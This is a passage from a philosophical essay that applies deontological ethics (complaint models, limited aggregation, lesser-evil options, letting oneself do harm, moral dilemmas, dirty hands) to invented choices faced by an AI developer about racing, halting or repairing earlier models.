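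Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected that the government had no right to decide that some people should die in place of others. The deception still went ahead in some form, though how many lives it saved is uncertain.

Before the event, a family in the southern suburbs could complain only about a somewhat greater chance of being hit. The V-1s killed about 6,000 people, so the average Londoner's risk was roughly one in a thousand, and the deception changed it by some fraction of that. After the event, someone fatally injured in Croydon could complain that the bomb would have flown over if the government hadn't lied. But if the government had done nothing, someone in Westminster could have complained just as strongly, and there would probably have been more such people. So the deception seems better whether we compare complaints before or after the event, unless it matters that the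 government would have helped to cause the deaths in Croydon and only failed to prevent those in Westminster.

Burri uses this case to ask when a government may put some of its people at greater risk to reduce the risk to others, and whether moving the bombs showed equal concern for everyone. In the government's defence, it didn't need anyone in the suburbs to die, since its plan would have worked best if every bomb had landed in an empty field. Also, although it couldn't ask people in the south for their consent without alerting the Germans, it had a duty to protect them as well as their neighbours further north.

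RACE's risk is easier to justify than the deception's in one respect, because RACE lowers everyone's chance of being killed, while the deception lowered some people's chances by raising other people's. But a company has less authority than a wartime government to make such a decision, and less excuse for not asking. The deception also had no equivalent of the 10 people who are certain to suffer.

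### Both measures applied to the example

To compare complaints in the invented example, we need to know how much worse death is than one of the certain harms. Suppose death is 10 times worse, so a complaint about a certain harm has a strength of 1 and a complaint about being killed has a strength of 10. Suppose also that the developer knows who is in the groups of 10, 20 and 100, and that nobody is in more than one group.

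Take first only the harm and risk that the developer itself imposes. Before the event, each exposed person's complaint against RACE is 10 × 0.000001, or a hundred-thousandth. The strongest complaint against each of the three options is therefore about 1, from the people it is certain to harm. Scanlon lets numbers break ties, so RACE comes first with 10 such complaints, HALT second with 20 and CONTINUE last with 100. (Each of the 10 also faces the catastrophe, so strictly the strongest complaint against RACE is 1.00001. It would be absurd to let that decide the matter.)

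If complaints are assessed after the event, RACE carries a one-in-a-million chance that 8 billion people will each have a complaint of 10. Rüger doesn't fully spell out his rule in the article, but one way to account for probability is to multiply the total complaint by it, which gives 8 billion × 10 × 0.000001 = 80,000. The injuries add 10, so RACE scores 80,010, compared with 20 for HALT and 100 for CONTINUE, and drops from first place to last. On this calculation, RACE falls behind HALT once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about one in 8 billion.

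The order also changes when we judge beforehand if RACE carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and the rival's release a 2% chance. Each exposed person now has a complaint of 0.1. The 10 have this complaint on top of their injury, so the strongest complaint against RACE is 1.1, while the strongest against HALT and CONTINUE is still 1. HALT is now best and RACE worst. It is peculiar that RACE ranks last because the 10 have slightly more to complain about, while the other 8 billion people make no difference.

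| Complaints that count | Order at one in a million | Order at one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event, developer's risk only | RACE, HALT, CONTINUE | HALT, CONTINUE, RACE |
| After the event, developer's risk only | HALT, CONTINUE, RACE | HALT, CONTINUE, RACE |
| Before or after, rival's risk counted equally | RACE, HALT, CONTINUE | RACE, HALT, CONTINUE |

If the rival's risk counts as much as the developer's, RACE ranks first in every case, because anyone can complain that halting leaves them in twice as much danger. Most deontologists would give that complaint less weight, because a developer that halts only fails to protect people from someone else. Judged after the event, HALT beats RACE only if a death the developer allows counts for less than about half as much as one it causes.

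### When can weaker complaints add up?

Many people agree that headaches can't add up to a death but find it hard to believe that 8 billion one-in-a-hundred chances of death count for nothing. Alex Voorhoeve defends a middle position called limited aggregation, in which weaker complaints can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is close enough to it in strength. A thousand lost legs might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

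Under Voorhoeve's test, a harm is close enough to death to count against it if a person may refuse to suffer that harm to save a stranger's life. Someone may refuse to give up a leg but may not refuse to put up with a headache, so only the loss of the leg counts.

In the invented example, suppose that a complaint counts only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest one opposing it. If the chance of killing everyone is one in a million, the exposed people's complaints are far too weak to count against Karl's, so a developer that judges beforehand and considers only the risk it imposes should race. If the chance is one in a hundred, each of their complaints is a tenth as strong as Karl's and does count. Together they equal 800 million complaints as strong as his, so the developer should halt. The verdict changes from racing to halting at one in 200, where each exposed person's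 complaint becomes a twentieth as strong as Karl's.

This gives the 8 billion a proper part in the decision, but their complaints start to count much too suddenly. At a risk just below one in 200, RACE carries nearly 40 million expected deaths, and none of them counts against injuring 20 people. Just above that limit, the complaints are worth 400 million. A different limit would only move the jump. The limit also makes too much depend on how thinly a risk is spread. A one-in-a-hundred chance of death for each of 800 people and a one-in-a-million chance for each of 8 million both kill eight people on average, but only the first would count against Karl's complaint.

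Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar difficulty for efforts to protect the far future. The expected benefits of preventing a catastrophe are vast in total, but she argues that each person's claim to that help is typically extremely weak, whether we judge it before or after the event. The people RACE endangers are at least alive now, but each faces only a one-in-a-million risk, so their individual claims are weak too.

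Limited aggregation might work better with complaints after the event, since someone who has been killed has a very strong complaint. But Steuwer argues that any precise version of this view leads to a dilemma, and that the view is still far from well defined. RACE shows why it is hard to state precisely. If the complaints of the 8 billion count in full because they would be strong in a catastrophe, they outweigh everything else even when a catastrophe is almost impossible. If we first discount them for improbability, they become as weak as they were before the event.

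### Permitted but not required

Deontologists don't always think that people have to choose the best option. Many of them think Thomson's bystander may turn the trolley onto one person as the lesser evil. Lazar and Graham expect most of those deontologists to deny that he has to. They call this permission a lesser-evil option.

Lazar and Graham argue that the bystander still seems free to leave the lever alone even if he won't see the result and will immediately forget the episode. His permission to refuse therefore doesn't seem to depend on how terrible killing someone would be for him. In any case, he has very little at stake compared with the people on the tracks.

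Or perhaps the two choices are roughly equal, so that neither is better. Suppose a trolley will kill 20 people. One lever kills one person and saves all 20, another kills two and saves only five, and nobody knows which is which. If doing nothing is roughly as good as pulling the first lever and better than pulling the second, then pulling a lever at random will nearly always be worse than doing nothing. With more than 20 people in danger, pulling at random is even worse by comparison, because the second lever falls further behind the first. But having more lives to save should surely justify taking more risk.

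Lazar and Graham think the bystander is permitted but not required to turn the trolley because a requirement is harder to justify. Requiring the bystander to kill the one man endorses his death more fully than permitting it does, and treats him more completely as a resource for saving others. Saving five lives can be enough to justify a permission but not a requirement. If enough lives were at stake, turning the trolley could become required.

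This creates a problem for decision theory, under which people should weight the reasons for each act by their probabilities and do whatever has most support. Lazar and Graham's rule, which they call COST+, is looser. An act is permissible if no other act is expected to be better, or if every better act would demand too much sacrifice from the agent, would be better only because it benefits the agent, or would impose unreasonable extra burdens on other people. The last of these conditions is why the bystander may leave the lever alone.

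Under the rule, the developer may not continue, because halting is better and imposes fewer costs, harming 20 people instead of 100. The two groups are different people, but Lazar and Graham tentatively treat those who bear costs as interchangeable. The rule would likewise require Foot's tram driver to steer towards the one man, though Thomson doubted that he has to.

Racing imposes 8,000 expected deaths to prevent 16,000. Lazar and Graham think it is probably wrong to turn a trolley onto two people to save five, and RACE has a worse ratio, saving only two people for each one it kills. The ratio is the same at one in a hundred. By that standard, RACE isn't a lesser evil. However, turning the trolley kills some people to save others, while RACE halves each person's risk, and Lazar and Graham accept that it makes a difference when the same people bear the harm of both options. If that makes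 RACE better than HALT, the developer may race. It may also halt if racing imposes more harm than morality can require. A company could then claim that it was allowed to race, but not that it had to.

The philosopher Helen Frowe would disagree, because she thinks that in most such cases people must choose the lesser evil (Gordon-Solmon 2023, *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*). She holds that we have a duty to prevent harm if we can do so without violating anyone's rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice ourselves. Lazar and Graham reply with a case in which a trolley is heading for Bill and a bystander can turn it onto Bob. Bob has freely agreed to let the bystander do this, though he would rather the bystander didn't. Turning the trolley would violate nobody's rights, but the bystander surely doesn't have to kill Bob. The example is persuasive, but it weighs only one life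 against another. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, racing would save 80 million expected lives on balance, and Lazar and Graham don't say how many it takes to turn a permission into a duty.

The answer also affects what other people may do. Lazar and Graham think it is often permissible to stop someone from inflicting a merely permitted harm when it would be wrong to stop them if morality required the harm. If racing is merely permitted, then a government, or the 10 themselves, might be justified in preventing it, even though the developer would do nothing wrong by racing.

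## May a developer do new harm to stop harm it has already set in motion?

So far, the danger that racing would prevent has come from a rival. A developer might have a better excuse for racing if the danger came from its own earlier work. Suppose it released a model last year for anyone to download, and now learns that the model will injure people. It can't recall the model because thousands of people have copies. If a stronger system could find and repair those copies, the developer might say it is racing to stop itself from harming people, which sounds easier to defend than harming some people to stop someone else from doing harm.

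### The poisoned tea

Philosophers have mostly tested this excuse on invented cases. In one from Jason Hanna, a woman has put lethal poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh discusses two additions to the story.

Suppose two strangers are drowning in a pond, and the woman has time either to pull them out or to warn the man. It seems she must warn him, even though someone who can save either one person or two should normally save the two. Now suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. It seems she must not drive over the stranger, even though someone who can't avoid killing either one person or two should normally kill only one.

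Philosophers use the term "letting oneself do harm" for allowing one's own past act to harm someone. This seems worse than allowing a harm one had no part in, such as a stranger's drowning, because otherwise the woman could go to the pond instead of warning the man. It seems less bad than doing harm now, because otherwise she could drive over one person to avoid killing two.

Thomson had already described a similar case in 1985. Her surgeon's five patients need organs because he was tired and carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If he lets them die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up the healthy young man to save them. Thomson gives the same answer even if the surgeon poisoned the five on purpose, to inherit their money, and has since repented. She thinks the young man's rights forbid the operation even though it would save five lives, and that the operation would not become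 permissible just because it also improved the surgeon's moral record.

She did allow an exception at the time. If a trolley is heading for five people, someone may turn it towards one, whoever set it moving. That would include the person who set it moving. A repair that shifted an old fault from many users to a few might fall under this exception, but a new system with faults of its own would not, because it would create a new threat. (Thomson later gave up the view that a bystander may turn the trolley, so the exception is less secure than it looks.)

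Not everyone will share the intuition about the pond. *Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1*, a blog post arguing against deontology, describes a man who plants a bomb in a park and then repents. He has time to defuse either his own bomb or two that other people planted, and each bomb will kill one person unless defused. His choice has the same structure as the poisoner's, but it is much less obvious that he should defuse his own bomb. Anyone who thinks he should defuse the other two has some reason to doubt the verdict about the tea.

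### Persson's paradoxes

Ingmar Persson argued that cases like these lead deontologists into contradiction. Suppose you push a man into a river and then don't hold out a hand to him. Not helping him only lets him die, so deontologists seem to permit it in circumstances where they forbid killing. But it also makes it true that you killed him, which they forbid.

In another of Persson's paradoxes, a woman has her finger on the trigger of a gun and feels a spasm coming on. Unless she suppresses it, her finger will tighten and the gun will kill a man. Persson assumes that if it is wrong to do something, it is also wrong to let oneself do it. Letting the spasm run its course then seems both permissible, because she only lets the man be killed, and impermissible, because she lets herself kill him.

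The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* call this framing unfortunate. Most deontologists compare doing harm with *merely* allowing it, and someone who lets her own act kill a man isn't merely allowing his death. This distinction removes the contradiction, but deontologists still have to say how bad it is to let oneself do harm, and why.

Persson rejects both of the obvious explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it mysterious why what we do now should matter more than what we did earlier. He thinks the other explanation, that what matters is that the act is our own, has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". The objection is that it is unclear why the poisoner should care more about the rights she violates than about the rights other people violate.

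Thomson has a good answer, which is that people can choose only among the options open to them now. The surgeon can't make it true that he never poisoned anyone, even by operating. He can only kill the young man and save five people, or leave him alone and let them die. This explains why the poisoner may not drive over the stranger, but not why she must leave the two people in the pond.

### What the poisoner owes her victim

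On Unruh's account, letting oneself do harm is a form of allowing harm, but one that carries a special obligation to the victim. The woman wronged the man by putting him at risk, and people who wrong someone ought to prevent the resulting harm if they can. So she must warn him before she helps strangers. But she may not drive over anyone to warn him, for much the same reason that a thief may not rob one person to repay another.

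This also gives Unruh a reply to the charge of self-indulgence. The woman should hurry back to the teapot because of what she owes the man who drinks from it, and her reason doesn't have to involve her own moral record.

Hanna had considered and rejected this explanation because it doesn't seem to cover harm that someone will do in the future. In his example, a person will become violent while sleepwalking unless she buys an expensive drug. Giving the money to charity would prevent much more harm, but it still seems that she ought to buy the drug, even though she hasn't wronged anybody yet.

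Unruh answers that we can also have obligations to people whom we can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere. This answer is useful to people who, like Thomson, doubt that there is a right against risk as such. They may deny that the poisoner wrongs the man before he drinks, but can agree that she will wrong him if he drinks.

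The obligation may not depend on blame. Unruh imagines that the woman put arsenic in the tea by mistake, because one of the victims had mislabelled the sugar jar. As soon as she finds out, she should still go back to save the people who will drink it. Unruh compares her with Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every precaution and ought to take some responsibility for it. If Unruh is right, a developer that tested its model carefully before publishing it would still owe the people it endangered more than it owes strangers.

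It is hard to say how much more weight one's own harms should get. In another of Unruh's cases, the woman isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either go back for the tea or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh finds it intuitive that the woman may go back even if she is only 75% sure that the tea is poisoned, but admits that deontologists need a strong justification for giving one's own acts so much weight. A company that followed this intuition might spend its whole safety budget on uncertain harms from its own models and do nothing about more certain harms from other companies' models.

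### Old emissions and old models

Unruh developed her account with climate change in mind. A government that pays for coal-fired power stations helps to cause harm that may arrive decades later. If, 50 years from now, that country's government can prevent the harm and doesn't, she thinks it will have let itself do harm, even though different people will be in office. So to meet its obligations, a rich country has to deal with its past emissions as well as keep its present ones low.

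This works only if the agent that set the harm in motion still exists when the harm could be stopped. Unruh's example is a city council that years ago bought cheap switchboards for its railway. If they become faulty and the council doesn't replace them, it lets itself do harm. A pressure group that could have persuaded the council to act only allows the harm. By this test, a developer remains responsible for last year's model even if it has since changed its chief executive. A security firm that could repair copies of the model is more like the pressure group.

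A single household's emissions make no perceptible difference to the climate, so Unruh has to consider whether "we" can mean the developed nations, a government or a city. A published AI model, by contrast, usually comes from one company, so it is easier to say who has which obligations. But if people are hurt only because a user has altered the model, the company's part in the harm may be no clearer than the household's.

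### Is it better to wrong a few people now than more people later?

Unruh's account doesn't let the developer harm anyone to protect its earlier victims. Some deontologists think people should reduce the number of rights they themselves violate over time, even if this means violating some now. In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations*, Côté (2021) defends a duty to violate a smaller number of rights when that is the only way to prevent oneself from later violating a larger number that are at least as stringent. Côté argues that this duty follows from widely accepted requirements of consistency in our choices.

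Suppose the captain of a ship can't stop her engines. She can steer into a rowing boat now and kill the one person in it, or hold her course and kill five rowers in ten minutes. A simple argument from consistency might be that she should hit the single rower now. Its premises are that she should choose the collision that kills fewer people if both would happen at the same moment, and that a ten-minute delay shouldn't reverse her choice.

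The argument is persuasive when the captain has no chance of avoiding the five. If she might still find a way to stop, she has a reason to wait, because hitting the one rower now would certainly kill him. Most real predictions about our own future wrongs also leave us a chance to avoid them. A man who expects to steal from five people next week can decide not to, so he would be foolish to steal from one person today to prevent those thefts.

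Because a constraint concerns each person's own acts, the captain may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. But Johnson points out that this reasoning gives her no guidance when killing one person would stop her from killing five *herself*. It might even seem to favour killing the one.

Johnson calls this the intrapersonal paradox of deontology, because it arises within a single person's life. On her view, constraints apply at a particular time, so killings the captain might commit later can't cancel the captain's reason not to kill today. This solution rejects the captain's second premise, since it lets a delay make a difference. It protects the single rower, but five people die because they happen to be ten minutes further away, and Persson would again ask why the present should matter so much.

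Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, emphasises the relation between an agent and the people she would wrong. Steuwer argues that this relation explains why we may not violate a constraint to minimise our own violations, and that this explanation doesn't make us excessively concerned with ourselves. The single rower could tell the captain that sparing her other victims doesn't change how she is treating *him*.

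The rower can fairly say this, but so can each of the five. All six are at risk of being killed by the same captain, so her relation to the one rower doesn't obviously differ from her relation to the others, except in time. The poisoner's case is easier for Steuwer, because the poisoner has finished acting on the people who will drink the tea but would have to run over the stranger on the road now.

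Côté's duty concerns violations that people would otherwise commit later, so whether it covers harm already in motion depends on when the poisoner violates her victim's right. Suppose she poisons the tea at nine and the man dies at four. It sounds wrong to say that she had killed him by half past nine, when he was still alive, but also wrong to say that she was killing him at four, when she may have been asleep.

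If the violation happens at four, Côté's duty seems to cover the poisoner, who may then have to drive over one stranger to save her two victims. The duty would also apply to Thomson's surgeon, since he could avoid five violations by committing one. Most people will find that very hard to believe. A defender of the duty would do better to limit it to acts the agent has yet to perform, as in the captain's case.

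### Fifty people next month

Suppose clinics in many countries set doses of medicine using copies of the developer's model from last year. Next month, a fault in the copies will seriously injure 50 patients. Nobody knows which clinics have copies, so a warning won't reach them in time. The developer can repair the copies only by releasing a stronger system now, but that system will injure 5 other people just as seriously.

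| View | May the developer harm the 5? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple consequentialism | It must | 5 injuries are better than 50 |
| Letting oneself do harm is the same as doing it | Yes, and perhaps it must | The developer harms either 5 people or 50 |
| Letting oneself do harm is the same as merely allowing it | No | Helping the 50 doesn't justify harming the 5 |
| Thomson | No | Its record doesn't weaken the rights of the 5 |
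| Unruh | No | Its debt to the 50 is weaker than the constraint against harming the 5 |
| Johnson | No | The constraint forbids harming the 5 now |
| Steuwer | Probably not | The 5 can object to what it would do to them |
| Côté | It must, if it violates the rights of the 50 next month | Otherwise the duty doesn't apply |

The table leaves out thresholds. A moderate deontologist might permit the release if the old model were going to injure 50 million people. Unruh's account could lower the threshold a little, because the developer has a stronger reason to protect its own victims than to protect strangers. But neither she nor Thomson says how many victims it would take, and the surgeon's case suggests that saving five lives isn't enough to justify taking one.

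On Unruh's account, a developer that refuses to harm the 5 should still do whatever it can for the 50 without harming others. It could pay people to find copies of the model, and offer treatment to anyone it failed to protect. It might also have to take engineers off a project that would help more than 50 strangers, just as the poisoner has to leave the two people in the pond. A company that said it had no choice but to race would need to show that it had tried these things first.

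Suppose the developer releases the new system anyway, and the repairs are under way but the 5 haven't been injured yet. Withdrawing the system would save them but put the 50 back in danger. In a similar case with two buttons, Hanna thinks a deontologist would have to stop an action that was wrong to start, because otherwise it would be wrong to begin harming someone but permissible to continue when one could easily stop.

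Unruh isn't sure. She suggests that starting the rescue may have changed the situation, so that the 50 are no longer under threat and withdrawing the system would create the threat a second time. She doesn't think counting the people in each group will settle the matter, because either line of reasoning could require saving the smaller group. The developer should withdraw the system if undoing a wrong has priority, but leave it in place if not recreating a threat has priority. She gives an example of the same problem from climate policy, where a country might adopt green technology that causes new diseases and then have to decide whether to stop using it.

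### If the model still runs on the developer's servers

A developer that has kept the old model on its own servers can usually turn it off. The 50 patients are then safe, and the developer has no reason to release a stronger system that injures 5 people. The developer faces a conflict only if turning the model off would also harm 5 people, perhaps because they came to depend on it as Karl did.

In that case the developer should turn the system off. If it doesn't, next month's injuries will come from a system it is still running, so it will be doing harm and not just allowing the effects of an earlier act to continue. Thomson describes a second surgeon in this position, who must either give five people a lethal drug now or perform an operation that kills one. As with the tram driver, she thinks he may kill the one.

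Johnson's constraint forbids harming the 5 today, while the injuries to the 50 are still in the future. But if the developer can still turn the model off next month, it will then face both harms at once, and the balance of reasons will favour harming fewer people. Meanwhile, the developer could help the 5 find another service. Johnson and Côté would give different advice only if today were the last chance to turn the model off.

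So a developer that controls its model may have to harm 5 people to protect 50, while one that has published its model may not. This might seem to reward giving up control. Unruh considers someone who expects to face the choice between the two buttons and doesn't know what she ought to do. She can now press a third button that will disable the means of undoing her act, sparing her the decision. If people ought to undo their wrongs when they can, it seems they also ought not to give up the ability to do so.

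Publishing a model permanently removes that chance, so a developer needs a reason strong enough to justify publishing even if the model has faults that nobody has found yet. Possible reasons are that outsiders can study a published model, and that the developer can't take it away from someone like Ines once she has downloaded it.

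## Can every option be wrong?

If a developer has encouraged people like Karl to depend on its system, even its least bad option may be wrong. The developer would then be in a genuine moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the usual definition, in which someone ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other.

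In most moral conflicts, at least one option isn't wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. The man ought to return it, but he also ought to protect people from harm, which clearly matters more. He can give the weapon back when the friend recovers.

A choice can also be agonising when one option is clearly right. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, describe a soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die, because stopping would endanger his comrades and break direct orders. He may be sure that he is doing the right thing and still find it heart-wrenching. (They call the soldier's choice a genuine dilemma and use "ultimate" for cases in which every option is wrong. Philosophers more often keep "genuine" for those.)

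Not knowing what to do isn't enough for a dilemma either. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, notes that hard cases may only show that people can fail to know what they ought to do. Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to war, may be an example. Perhaps he should go if he knew he would make a real difference to the fighting, and stay if he knew he would spend the war filling in forms. Not knowing which will happen doesn't make both choices wrong.

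### The argument from logic

Suppose Omar has promised to collect his niece from school at three and drive his neighbour to hospital at four. That morning the school announces that it will close at four instead. Neither promise matters more than the other. A well-known argument against dilemmas uses five claims about a case like this.

1. Omar ought to collect his niece.
2. Omar ought to drive his neighbour.
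3. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
4. If he ought to do something, he can do it.
5. He can't do both.

The first three claims imply that Omar ought to do both. The fourth then implies that he can, which contradicts the fifth. The fifth is true because he can't be in two places at once, so at least one of the first four is false.

| Claim given up | Who gives it up | What they can say about Omar |
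|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, who deny that there are dilemmas | He doesn't have both duties, though he may have a duty to keep one promise or the other |
| 3 | Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen | He has two duties, but no duty to do both things |
| 4 | E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg | He has a duty to do both things, although he can't |

Philosophers call the third claim the agglomeration principle. It isn't obviously true, because some kinds of recommendation don't combine. It may be sensible to accept a job in Leeds and sensible to accept one in Lisbon, but not to accept both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks Williams went too far by rejecting every use of the principle. If Omar ought to feed the cat and ought to water the plants, and has time for both, we want to conclude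 that he ought to do both.

The fourth claim, that "ought" implies "can", also seems to have exceptions. A man who has gambled away his rent can't pay it, but his landlady may think he still ought to. Someone who denies that genuine moral dilemmas exist can answer that the man ought to have kept the money, and now ought to apologise and pay what he can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an argument that is harder to rebut. Omar can't drive his neighbour without leaving his niece at school. If a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever that makes unavoidable, then his duty to drive his neighbour gives him a duty not to collect his niece. He also has a duty to collect her, so the same act is both required and forbidden. Even Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of duty that allowed this would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

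Defenders of dilemmas usually reply that duties don't spread in this way. A passer-by ought to bandage a man whom robbers have wounded. He can do that only if they have wounded the man, but it doesn't follow that they ought to have done so. This is a good reply to the principle in its most general form. It is less convincing if the principle covers only a person's own acts, since leaving the niece at school is Omar's own act.

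Neither argument shows that rules are inconsistent just because they sometimes conflict. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. She could do both in a world where clients never lied under oath, so the two rules are consistent by this definition, but they still conflict when a client does lie.

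The argument about Omar also seems to apply to the developer, whose problem consists of prohibitions. If all three options are wrong, the developer ought not to halt, ought not to continue and ought not to race. Together, these duties require it to do none of the three, which is impossible. Peter Vallentyne nevertheless argues that plausible principles about duty leave room for cases in which every option is forbidden, even if they rule out cases of two incompatible duties. Anyone who agrees with him but keeps the third and fourth claims has to deny that a wrong act is always one we ought not to do. Johnson denies this too, since she holds that Sylvia ought to break one promise but acts wrongly by breaking it.

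### Rules and rights that never conflict

Kant thought that duties can't conflict at all. Monkman (2018), in *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't*, quotes him as calling such a conflict "inconceivable", and describes an interpretation by Mark Timmons that makes this easier to believe. Lizbeth is hiding Tom from a murderous gang, and one of the gang asks her where he is. She has grounds for telling the truth and stronger grounds for protecting Tom. According to Timmons, only the stronger grounds produce a duty, so Lizbeth has no duty to tell the truth and faces no conflict of duties. (Kant himself notoriously thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer, so he might not have welcomed the example.)

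Donagan reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He held that moral rules are absolute but have unstated conditions, so when a rule seems to have an exception, the rule never applied to that case.

Philosophers can treat rights in the same way. The cabin owner's right, stated in full, might not include a right to keep out a backpacker who needs shelter from a blizzard. Feinberg thinks a full statement of the right to life would fill at least a book, and would have to settle when people may kill in war, in self-defence and as punishment. Nearly everyone believes in a right to life, but he expects that any full statement of it would split them into "a hundred quarreling sects". Nobody has written such a statement, so a developer couldn't consult one to find out whether its users' rights conflict.

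His other objection is much like Thomson's point about the steak. The backpacker owes the owner for the food, the window and the furniture, and we couldn't explain why if the owner's right had never covered blizzards. Feinberg adds that the backpacker should also thank the owner and express regret for the damage.

Someone who prefers fully stated rights could add another clause giving owners a right to payment after an emergency. That would explain the payment but not the regret, since a hotel guest also pays for his room and doesn't have to regret sleeping in it.

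Feinberg's view doesn't require a dilemma, though, because the backpacker can have a duty to leave the cabin alone and still be justified in not fulfilling it. Similarly, a developer could infringe the rights of 20 people without acting wrongly.

### Guilt after the best choice

In *Ethical consistency* (2009), first published in 1965, Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true and decides which one is false, she stops believing it. But someone who wants both to go to a concert and to stay at home may go to the concert and still wish she had stayed in. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire, because a duty doesn't disappear when someone acts on the one it conflicts with.

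Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what remains due, such as regret, apology or compensation, after someone has done harm for a good enough reason. Williams and Marcus took it as evidence that moral dilemmas exist. Sophie will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves from the camp guard, and we would think there was something wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only for people who have done wrong, then she does wrong either way.

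One reply is that Sophie should feel regret, not guilt. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but she won't think she has done wrong. Sophie's regret would be far worse than the medic's. But guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong, so to insist that Sophie ought to feel guilty is to assume that she is in a dilemma.

Another reply is that people can understandably feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Terrance McConnell, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sledge slides under Bill's car. Bill could not have seen him coming. A friend might suggest therapy for Bill's guilt, but it would be disturbing if Bill said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology.

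These replies show that guilt is unreliable evidence of wrongdoing, but we may still want to know why a defeated duty should continue to matter. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Rights could supply that step in some cases. The backpacker regrets the damage because the cabin still belonged to somebody else, however badly he needed it.

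Lane (2025) observes that distress after a right act can be evidence of unavoidable wrongdoing only if we give up the very natural belief that an act can't be wrong if it is right all things considered. How much this matters depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, uses the word for acts that are an appropriate ground for condemnation, blame or guilt, and points out that dilemmas matter less if it implies less. If an act were wrong whenever somebody had a justified complaint about it, every option would obviously be wrong in some situations, but it is much harder to believe that Sophie deserves blame whichever child she saves.

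### Equal claims and incomparable values

Sophie's choice poses another problem for opponents of dilemmas. In Plato's case, one rule overrides another, but Sophie's duty to each child comes from the same rule, and a rule can't override itself. Opponents answer that her real duty is to save one child *or* the other. This answer is natural for rescues. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one, hardly anybody thinks she does wrong by saving one and not the other.

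It is less natural to say this about Sophie. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane suggest that people may see her case differently because she has to choose one of her own children to die. On one view, making that choice is absolutely wrong, even though both children will die if she refuses. On another, she does nothing wrong, however it feels, because she is doing the best she can. The developer is more like Sophie than like the swimmer, because it would injure people, not just fail to reach them.

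Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that breaking them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. If two such requirements conflict, a person fails morally whatever she does. It isn't clear whether the certain harms in the developer's example are bad enough to qualify, because they are serious but not fatal. Permanent blindness might be bad enough, but losing a job probably isn't.

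Sartre's student illustrates a different way in which neither duty might override the other. He can give his mother comfort that is almost certain, or make an uncertain contribution to a much larger cause. If these claims on him were equal, any small addition to one side should decide the choice. But if he learned that his mother's roof also needed mending, he would probably be as torn as before, which suggests that the claims aren't equal and that there may be no common scale for comparing them.

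Even if the student's two duties can't be ranked, it doesn't follow that he acts wrongly whatever he does. If neither of two careers is better than the other, most people conclude that a graduate may choose either. The student is in a dilemma only if a duty stays in force until something outweighs it. Defenders of dilemmas accept that duties work this way, while opponents can say that he is free to choose between them.

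### Dirty hands

People in power may face a related problem. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who has won office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony's capital to negotiate, he learns that bombs hidden by rebels in apartment buildings will go off within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders his men to torture the prisoner.

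Walzer thinks an order like this can be right in utilitarian terms and still leave the politician guilty of a moral crime. A utilitarian might answer that the politician isn't guilty, but that it is useful for him to feel guilty because people who feel guilty are slower to break rules. Walzer replies that anyone who accepted this explanation would probably stop feeling guilty.

He also appeals to how people defend themselves. Hamlet, who has been cruel to his mother, says he must be cruel only to be kind. He admits a fault and gives a good reason for it. If the rule against cruelty no longer applied to him, he would have no fault to admit.

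In Walzer's milder example, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local boss. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters want him to make the deal, and want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. For the same reason, someone might prefer that the company leading the AI race be one that dislikes racing, though its scruples protect people only if they change what it does.

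These cases aren't clearly dilemmas on the usual definition. Walzer says the politician faces a genuine dilemma but also thinks the politician should put the good of the community first, a combination the encyclopedia's entry describes as strange. It is less strange if Walzer shares Johnson's view that people sometimes ought to do what is wrong.

Walzer's politicians have also chosen a career in which they can expect such decisions, and he says his examples don't show what it would be like to face one by accident. An AI company has chosen its position too, but unlike the politicians, it has no authority from voters to act on their behalf.

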